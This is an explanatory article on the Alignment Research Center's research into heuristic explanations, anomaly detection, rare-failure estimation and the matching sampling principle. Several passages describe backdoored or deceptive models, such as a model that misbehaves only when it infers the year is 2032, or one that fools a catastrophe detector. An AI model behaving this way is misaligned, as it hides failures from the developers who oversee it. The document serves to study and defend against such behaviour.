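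### Why proof is too strict

All of this assumed a formal definition of explanation. Proof has one, and computers can check proofs, but developers could not expect to prove much about a large predictor. For example, ARC didn't expect anyone to prove that, in a predictor's simulation of a room full of atoms, a diamond present at one moment will probably still be there at the next.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for something weaker than proof in the way mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate. An estimate only has to take account of the structure that somebody has noticed, and people can revise it later, whereas a proof has to rule out every possible coincidence.

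The paper's central rule is the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two events are related, the chance that both happen is taken to be the product of their separate chances. More generally, for two quantities X and Y with averages E[X] and E[Y], the default estimate is:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

The paper illustrates the rule with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. The prime number theorem implies that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near a million, the chance is about 1 in 13.8. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)².

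This gives roughly N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or 5,240 when N is a million. That estimate is a little low because smaller numbers are more often prime. Adding up 1/(ln x)² over all x up to a million gives about 6,250.

The two events are not independent, though. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 pushes the other way. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 3/4. Larger primes give similar corrections:

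| Argument added | Multiply by | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| Density of primes only | – | 6,250 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 2 | 12,490 |
| Neither is a multiple of 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Neither is a multiple of 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| The same for all larger primes | about 0.94 | 8,250 |

The actual number of pairs is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. Chance matters more over short ranges. For example, the simple estimate gives about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four.

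The first correction in the table is valid, but it increases the estimate's error from about 1,900 to about 4,300. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to improve with every argument, and they warn that someone who selects arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed. ARC therefore has to find explanations without biasing the answer, a problem it later listed as "cherry-picking".

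A new argument can also overturn an estimate. The presumption of independence gives the same initial estimate of 6,250 for pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3. The paper's other example is the equation a³ + b³ = c³, which has no solution in positive whole numbers, although a simple heuristic argument gives a probability of 1 that it has one. A formula that turns any solution into a larger one shows that solutions are not independent of one another, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. The probabilities from a heuristic argument therefore allow for chance but not for structure that people have overlooked.

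### What a heuristic estimator should do

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" sets the goal of finding a program, called a heuristic estimator, that evaluates heuristic arguments as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression X for some number and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns its best guess in light of them, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). With no arguments, it returns a default guess. It needs to accept several arguments at once because another argument can always change the estimate, but it does not have to come up with any itself.

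Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants:** it estimates a plain number, such as 7, as that number.
- **Linearity:** its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that stops the estimator from ever guessing a negative number.
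- **Irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has nothing to do with X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Repetition and order:** it makes no difference if someone repeats the arguments or rearranges them.
- **Presumption of independence:** if no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

They show why linearity matters with an example of a bad estimator, which always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest values anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else is known about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The bad estimator guesses ½ for each, so its guesses add up to 2. A reasonable guess would be ¼ for each.

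The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties were informal, because nobody had defined when an argument is "irrelevant" or gives "no reason" to think two quantities are related.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) proposed testing candidate estimation methods on small logical circuits, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. In one example, the output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each intermediate value is 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8. Treating the two as independent gives a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%, that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, because the intermediate values share an input. Pointing out the shared input should correct the estimate. A neural network also computes its output from many intermediate values, most of which have inputs in common. The paper's attempt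 at a general method, cumulant propagation, tracks selected correlations, but the version for logical circuits often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that a new argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

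Their example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all 20 proofs the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum. Before it is given any proofs, the estimator should predict that its later estimate will be 90.

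The paper writes the estimator as G. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set, the requirement is:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The authors call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that the error in G's estimate of Y should be uncorrelated, by G's own estimate, with its estimate of any other quantity X from all or some of the same arguments. Otherwise G could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

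Neither requirement helps much in building an estimator. Both concern G's estimates of its own output, so nobody can apply them to a simple case without having the code for G. G could also satisfy iterated estimation without being any better at estimating, by detecting questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate.

The authors therefore tried a requirement that they could check from outside: G's errors should average out over a known collection of problems. They found problems with this requirement on two simple tasks. For one of them, estimating the average product of several correlated random variables, they proved that accurately combining two natural estimates by a weighted sum is computationally intractable in general.

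The other task was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. One approach combined three reasonable estimates by a standard statistical method that makes the errors average out. But for a 3 × 3 table with one 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is negative, although a table with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Another natural way to combine the estimates avoided this, but its errors did not average out. The choice of which collection of problems to average over also seemed arbitrary.

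ARC's researchers gave up on the outside check and proposed no replacement. By October 2024, ARC had a clearer idea of what it wanted from an estimator and good reasons to reject one way of formalising those requirements, but it still had no estimator that met them.

### Surprise accounting

Even with an estimator, ARC would need some way to tell a good explanation from a poor one. In June 2024 Jacob Hilton proposed surprise accounting, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The idea is to count how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained, including any coincidence in the explanation itself:

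total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise in the behaviour, given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10 bits. A lower total surprise means a better explanation.

Take a circuit with 10 inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 for all 1,024 combinations. If each output is treated as a coin toss, this behaviour has a surprise of 1,024 bits. Somebody then notices that the circuit contains two blocks of 20 gates with the same wiring, that each gate in one block has the same type as its counterpart in the other, and that the circuit outputs 1 whenever the blocks agree. If there are four equally likely gate types, each match has a surprise of 2 bits, so the 20 matches have a surprise of 40 bits. Given these matches, the circuit has to output 1, so its behaviour adds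 no further surprise and the total falls from 1,024 bits to 40.

Someone could also prove that the circuit always outputs 1 by running it on every combination of inputs. That proof is rigorous, but it leaves 1,024 separate coincidences unexplained and doesn't lower the total surprise. An argument that identifies the structure of a computation can therefore score better under surprise accounting than one that only checks the result.

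Hilton described ARC's work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. This is very reliable, but large neural networks seem far too complicated for it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside a network and describe what its parts do, usually in ordinary language. They don't need a proof, but a person has to judge whether the description is right. ARC wanted an explanation that a computer could find and check, that could be uncertain, and that nobody would need to understand. ARC also supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who used interpretability to find compact proofs about how well a model performs.

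Surprise accounting was not yet precise enough to use as an automatic score. The Alignment Research Center later called it an informal framework with many missing details. In the circuit example, the 40 bits depend on assuming that all four types of gate are equally likely, and there is no such obvious starting assumption for a trained network.

### Tests of anomaly detection, and its status in 2026

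Christiano had encouraged other researchers to test anomaly detection without waiting for a definition of explanation. He thought they could find hard anomaly detection problems in existing models, though not hard cases of ELK. His cleanest example was a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. A defender who sees such an input has to recognise that the output comes from the backdoor. The task would be harder if the defender had to choose a detection method before the attacker designed the backdoor.

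He also suggested more natural distinctions. For example, when a character in a language model's story screams, the model may represent the character as frightened or as excited. Given many examples of frightened screams, a good detector should flag an excited one.

EleutherAI tried something similar with "quirky" language models, which are deliberately trained to make systematic errors when a particular name appears in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors learned what a model's internal features look like in a training environment, then had to flag test cases that differed substantially from it. The researchers compared many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods might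 be good enough where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and ways of evaluating them.

How accurate an anomaly detector needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases. Developers who use it to clean training data lose 1% of their good examples, which is probably acceptable. But if they run it on a billion cases, of which 1,000 are attempts at something catastrophic, it flags about 10 million harmless cases and misses 10 of the dangerous ones.

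The experiments are only indirect evidence about ARC's proposal, because the detectors compared statistical features and did not use heuristic explanations. They show that a model's internal features can sometimes reveal an unusual mechanism. Nobody has built the formal method, so the experiments can't show whether it would do better.

In June 2026, Mike Winer's overview for ARC listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda. Winer thought it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, and that the hope that it would work seemed sensible when stated in plain English. But he wrote that no one had yet stated that hope as a precise mathematical conjecture and that there was no serious evidence for it. He could not say how anomaly detection would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.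 ARC had mostly set it aside while it worked on understanding why models achieve a low loss.

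## From rare failures to matching random sampling, 2024 and 2025

ARC had found two uses for heuristic explanations. One was anomaly detection, and the other was estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically when the failure is too rare to show up in tests. In October 2024 Jacob Hilton published an overview of how the two fitted together, and over the following year estimating rare failures became the centre of ARC's work.

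### Hilton's map of the agenda

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Hilton divides most of ARC's research between two subproblems of intent alignment, ELK and alignment robustness. Alignment robustness, which a deceptive model lacks, means that an AI keeps trying to do what its operators want when it meets inputs unlike those in its training data.

Hilton hoped heuristic explanations would help with both. If developers could explain how a model might produce a rare, disastrous output, they could estimate the probability of that output and choose models for which no such explanation exists. For ELK, his main hope was still anomaly detection.

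The worst-case standard applies to explanations too, so every possible behaviour must have one. Hilton calls this the no-coincidence principle and accepts that a counterexample could be an obstacle to the whole approach. He also lists smaller difficulties. Explaining everything a model does will probably be too hard, so the search has to concentrate on whatever could lead to catastrophe. Some weights may also have no explanation except that they match a measured average, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess.

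In the comments, Dmitry Vaintrob objected that the whole map depended on heuristic explanations. Vaintrob thought they were a productive way to study independence in complicated systems, but saw no strong evidence that a theory of independence was the right foundation for explaining networks in general. As a comparison, Vaintrob cited Stephen Wolfram, who believes that ideas about cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, will lead to a theory of all physics. Wolfram could draw a similar map with automata at the root, but it would not show that physics works that way.

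Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending a mathematical approach over one that relies on researchers' stories about what a network is doing. He was less attached to independence assumptions, and he thought ARC had spent too much time on lists of properties an ideal estimator should have.

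### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that never appears in training can still matter. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that some systems will handle far more inputs in use than in training. A rare failure can also become common if the inputs change, for instance because users look for prompts that make the model misbehave.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless the check finds that it is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. To catch this by testing, the developers have to write an input that passes this check, but a capable model may detect that the dates on forged newspaper articles don't fit their contents.

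Their task would be easier if they could estimate very small probabilities. They could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the forgeries would be convincing, and they would not have to find those few. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three fire. An algorithm that examines the network could detect this risk even if nobody knows how to make the three fire together, and developers could then train the model to remove it. They would still have to think of roughly the right kind of situation. Hilton admitted that this is a difficulty for any adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them.

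Mark Xu had made the case for estimators that don't need to run the model on particular inputs in September 2024, in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Eric Neyman's update for ARC, published in November 2025, shows how developers could use one in training. Let M be the model and C a catastrophe detector, which reads M's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The detector might be a team of existing language models that investigate each output carefully. Let D be a distribution over inputs. The developers then do two things at once:

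1. They adjust D to make catastrophes more frequent.
2. They adjust M to make catastrophes on D less frequent.

Both steps need the value of E[C(M(x))], the probability that an input x drawn from D leads to a catastrophe.

Neyman sees two main problems. The first is that a model smarter than the detector may fool it. ARC proposes to address this with anomaly detection, but nobody has yet worked out how to do that. The second is that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from random inputs is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. Developers can't avoid this by running the detector on every output after release, because the detector may be much slower than the model.

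Neyman uses a simple example to show how knowledge of a system's structure could help. Suppose someone examines C and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that, on inputs from D, the conditions are independent and each holds once in a million times. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one catastrophe. Seeing each of the three conditions hold once would take about a million inputs per condition, or 3 million in total. An estimate accurate to within 10 or 20 per cent would take about a hundred times as many inputs in either case.

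The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If all three always held at the same time, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. That could happen in a model like Hilton's, where all three might hold as soon as the model infers that the year is 2032.

### The experiments of 2024

Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, and Hilton had already tested several ways of estimating small probabilities in real but tiny language models. They used three transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two and four layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. These models each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the model's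 output, and they used the output of one particular token, chosen in advance, as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

The researchers wrote eight input distributions, each drawing its tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal digits, others produce English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and one starts with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continues in capital letters. The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions and got similar results when they ran the finished methods on the other four.

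To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rarest would have come up only about four times, so their measured probabilities were rough. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times, too few for most of the targets to come up even once under plain sampling.

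**Importance sampling** draws inputs that are likely to produce the target more often than they normally occur, then gives them less weight to correct for this. Suppose a model outputs the target when, and only when, the input ends in "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. If half the sampled inputs end in "zebra", half will produce the target. Those inputs are 500,000 times as common in the sample as they normally are, so each counts as 1/500,000 of an input. The estimate is ½ × 1/500,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried one version that considers each token position separately and another that takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens.

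**Activation extrapolation** works without an input that produces the target. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. The more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids going through them one by one. If the target depends about equally on both parts, estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes only about 10,000 runs. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

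Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by its Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
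| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

None of these methods was very accurate. A method whose estimates were always four times too low, or always 11 times too high, would score about 1.5. Importance sampling did best on all three models. Quadratic logit decomposition beat plain sampling. With many more samples, it improved only up to a point and remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that its independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

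They were still interested in activation extrapolation, for two reasons. First, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target, which can be impossible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Treating the bits as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of a particular output, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Second, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do, while activation extrapolation could give them a new way to make failures rarer.

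The experiments were far from the situations that worry ARC. The inputs were strings of unrelated tokens and the output was a single token, whereas a dangerous AI would probably act through long outputs or through a plan carried out in the world. The models also gave the same output every time for the same input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues consider randomness in the outputs, since a model that answers billions of queries a day will occasionally give a harmful answer even if that answer is very unlikely for the query.

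The ranking also depends on how the scoring treats different errors. The importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. Their own loss is finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

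They also propose a new method that works on activations. It treats a rare event as a series of more common steps, just as six successive steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. When the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method beats the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalizes underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might well prefer that bias.

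### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC went back to networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Neyman writes that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimator was good enough. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account, describes a related difficulty with ELK, which made sense as philosophy but was hard to translate into experiments on current models.

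The new benchmark was random sampling. ARC conjectured that if anyone can estimate a quantity by sampling, a mechanistic estimator can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computation, provided somebody points out the relevant structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle, or MSP. Neyman's statement of it uses the following notation:

- M_θ is a network with architecture M and parameters θ. It now includes the catastrophe detector, so its output is a number.
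- x is an input of random bits. The network may begin with a part that turns these bits into something realistic, such as a picture of an animal.
- π is the advice, a string that describes the network's structure.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time.
- G_M is the estimator for architecture M.

In the first version, for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M such that, for all parameters θ, there is a short π for which three things hold at every ε greater than 0:

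1. G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

The O means "at most some fixed multiple of". Both limits are what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 inputs. If the network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is ¼ and the limit on the squared error is 0.000025, an error of half a percentage point.

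"Short" means that π is at most a fixed multiple of θ's size. ARC wants developers to be able to learn the advice while they train the network, which would be too slow if the advice were much larger than the network. Neyman also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its size. The advice, like a heuristic explanation, need not make sense to a person.

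### Keeping the answer out of the advice

Neyman presents this version as a failed first attempt. For any particular θ, the quantity to estimate is a single number, so the advice can contain that number and the estimator can output it, without either capturing anything about how the network works.

To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator must now estimate the average output over all x for a given c. The advice is fixed before c is drawn at random, so to contain the answer it would have to contain the answers for nearly every context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, far too many to list in a string the size of a network. An estimator that does well must therefore have learned something more general about θ. The change has less effect when there are few contexts, since a list of 1,024 answers would easily fit, but the principle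 also has to hold for architectures with enormous numbers of contexts.

In the version that ARC stands behind, the error limit is an average over contexts:

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Neyman explains that ARC does not require the estimator to be accurate on every context c because it considers this too demanding. The network might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Since π can't depend on c, the estimator would then have to analyse even the hardest program without any advice about it.

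The principle does require something similar when the program is θ, because the advice may then depend on the program. If M is a universal computer that runs any program for up to a million steps, then under the principle a single estimator can handle all such programs, given suitable advice about each. Such an estimator would handle every other case too, since any network can be rewritten as a program.

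### Training and explaining together

The main version covers only the existence of good advice. That doesn't help a developer who can't find the advice, so Neyman adds a "train and explain" version.

Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. For every T, there must be an explainer E that turns the same seed into advice π and runs in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The error limit now applies to the average error over both seeds and contexts.

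The explainer runs beside the training algorithm. Each time gradient descent changes the weights, the explainer can update the advice to describe any new structure. If the explainer takes as long as the training, the alignment tax is 100%, which Neyman was willing to accept. The main version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so the training algorithm can choose the worst parameters and the explainer can choose the most helpful advice.

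The estimator doesn't have to check that the advice is true. Suppose T tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E observes the search, so its advice can include this fact, but it can't include a short proof because there is no structural reason for the high average. Neyman considers it acceptable for the estimator to rely on unproven advice, since the developers run E themselves and the guarantee covers E's whole output. Making the advice verifiable would require multiplying the estimator's running time by the size of θ, which is about a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

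### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling already meets the time limit and, on average, the error limit. Without the third requirement, the principle would be true but useless, because the estimator could just use sampling. The conjecture's meaning therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

ARC's working definition of a mechanistic estimator distinguishes deduction from induction. Someone who runs a network on 100 inputs and gets a large output each time will expect, by induction, large outputs on other inputs. They assume that the large outputs have some reason that also applies to the other inputs, without knowing what it is. A mechanistic estimator has to find the reason before it can generalise.

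Mike Winer gives an example from number theory in his 2026 overview for ARC. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 when i has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ(i) over all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

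Someone using sampling picks m of these numbers at random and averages their values of λ. This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the sampled ones.

A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. Its initial estimate of S is therefore 0. It can then check the same m numbers, but each result changes only that number's own contribution to the average, so the estimator divides the total by 2³⁰ instead of m.

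Suppose m is 1,000 and the values add up to 20. The sampling estimate is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The mechanistic estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, S is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is typically off by about that much. A sampling estimate based on 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03, which is about a thousand times more.

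The estimator could do very badly if its presumptions are wrong. Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages out to zero. Winer notes that independence follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the values of λ cancel out about as well as coin tosses do, as this estimate requires. ARC claims only that when such a presumption fails, there is an argument that explains the failure, and that somebody could give this argument to the estimator as advice.

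The example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which numbers to check. Neyman's rule of thumb that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling is therefore only approximate, as he says himself. Winer's rule limits what an estimator may conclude from the cases it has checked, and it applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons fire together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume from this that they usually do. By this rule, Neyman's example of the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because although the multiplication relies on structure, the million inputs for each condition are ordinary sampling.

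Winer thinks this strictness could help against deceptive models, which exploit inferences from observed to unobserved behaviour. A mechanistic estimator is not allowed to make such inferences. Winer wants to break the network into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they "can't conspire against you". Splitting it into small parts isn't enough, because a plan can depend on how harmless parts interact.

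Hilton said in 2025 that ARC's researchers could now classify most methods as mechanistic or not with some confidence, but had no definition that anyone else could check. This limits the builder-breaker method, because a breaker who thinks that no mechanistic estimator can handle some network can't prove it until ARC defines exactly which estimators count.

### What is still worst-case

The versions of the principle differ in what has to hold in every case and what has to hold only on average:

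| | First version | Main version | Train and explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture M | Every | Every | Every |
| Parameters θ | Every | Every | Those that training produces |
| Training algorithm T | – | – | Every |
| Random seed s | – | – | Average |
| Context c | – | Average | Average |
| Tolerance ε | Every | Every | Every |
| Advice π | Best possible | Best possible | Found in comparable time |

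The main version takes the worst case over the network's parameters, so the principle has to hold even for networks that an attacker has designed to mislead the estimator and networks that no training method would ever produce. This is stricter than Christiano's 2021 standard, which covered only plausible cases. However, it assumes the estimator gets the best advice that exists, even if nobody could find that advice.

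The "train and explain" version requires an estimator to work for every training algorithm, but only on average over random seeds. If an algorithm produces a deceptive model from every seed, averaging doesn't weaken the requirement. The estimator may fail on a few unlucky seeds, but developers draw the seed at random, so they are unlikely to get one of those.

Averaging over contexts seems a more serious concession. Neyman limits the principle to questions that nobody has selected adversarially, but his training scheme deliberately adjusts D to make catastrophes more frequent. If c describes the distribution, the developers would be asking about exactly the kind of context that the average might not cover. The explainer would probably have to watch how they chose D as well as how they trained M. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more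 efficiently than sampling*, state the conjecture in a way that allows for this. Their estimator receives the training history, or the process that selected them, for any parameters involved. (The first of these authors is Wilson Wu of ARC, not Gabriel Wu.)

Winer's overview uses an easier, average-case version, in which the estimator has to match sampling on average over random networks of a given architecture. The parameters then serve as the context, and the estimator needs no advice. Much of ARC's mathematical progress since 2025 concerns this version, which covers randomly initialized networks but not trained ones.

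ARC hopes to use compression to get from the average case back to the worst case. If structure in a network's weights causes an estimator to err, the weights should have a shorter description. For example, one could describe AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, by giving the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. The trained weights are very unusual compared with random weights, but may be typical of what that procedure produces. An estimator that works on typical cases could then work from the short description. Neyman was unsure whether an explainer could find such descriptions as fast as training creates the structure. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

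### Why ARC expects to beat sampling

An estimator that only matched sampling would not solve the problem of rare failures. For the catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the limit at a budget of 3 million runs allows an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, nearly 600,000 times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would meet this limit for any budget up to about 10¹⁸ runs. Wu and colleagues also note that sampling does worse than a guess of zero once the probability is below one divided by the number of runs.

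ARC nevertheless aims only to match sampling in general because some networks leave little room to do better. Neyman describes a circuit with 100 input bits, only 10 of which affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of these 10 bits, for no deeper reason. The advice can identify which bits matter, but the estimator has to check the combinations itself.

If the estimator is limited to 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and assume that the rest are evenly divided. If the outputs are treated as coin tosses, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. With 1,024 runs, it can check every combination and get the exact answer, while sampling still has a typical error of about 1.6 points. If the network had no structure, the estimator would have nothing comparable to exploit.

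Training gives networks a great deal of structure that this circuit lacks. Neyman argues that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network must be able to use whatever structure its advice describes. In a trained network, that structure should explain much of the behaviour and leave less to check case by case, so he expects the estimator to do much better than sampling there, except perhaps when ε is tiny.

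This expectation rests mainly on the intuition that someone who understands a system can choose what to check, and so should do at least as well as someone who checks at random. The principle itself doesn't imply it, because an estimator could meet the stated limits on every network without beating sampling by much on any trained one. The argument also doesn't show that the structure of a trained network makes catastrophes easy to estimate, the way three independent conditions do.

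The strongest form of ARC's conjecture covers every way of estimating a quantity, including importance sampling. According to Wu and colleagues, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies.

The 2024 experiments offered little support for this, since importance sampling beat ARC's method on every model. Hilton said in his talk that ARC had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers, and he expected trained models to be much harder because an estimator has to find and use all their structure. In 2026 ARC beat plain sampling on wide networks with random weights, but Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as an open problem. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a random part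 and a part that training has selected to lower the loss.

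## Whether such explanations exist and can be found

ARC's plan depends on two unproven claims: that whatever a network does has an explanation, and that developers can find it using about as much compute as training the network took. Between 2024 and 2026, critics, including some who had worked at ARC, disputed both claims. ARC's own researchers proved one of the most awkward results for the plan.

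### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why his colleagues are often confident of unproved statements, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence, and nobody has seen any sign of a reason for it. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that such coincidences always have a reason, though the reason need not amount to a proof.

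The principle has to allow for luck, and Hilton explained in a comment that ARC does this by counting the number of possibilities. For example, ten bits are enough to specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about 10 will happen for no reason, and the principle does not apply to those.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned the idea into a conjecture precise enough that it could be false. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Every gate in these circuits can run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. The coincidence is that a circuit has property P, meaning that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

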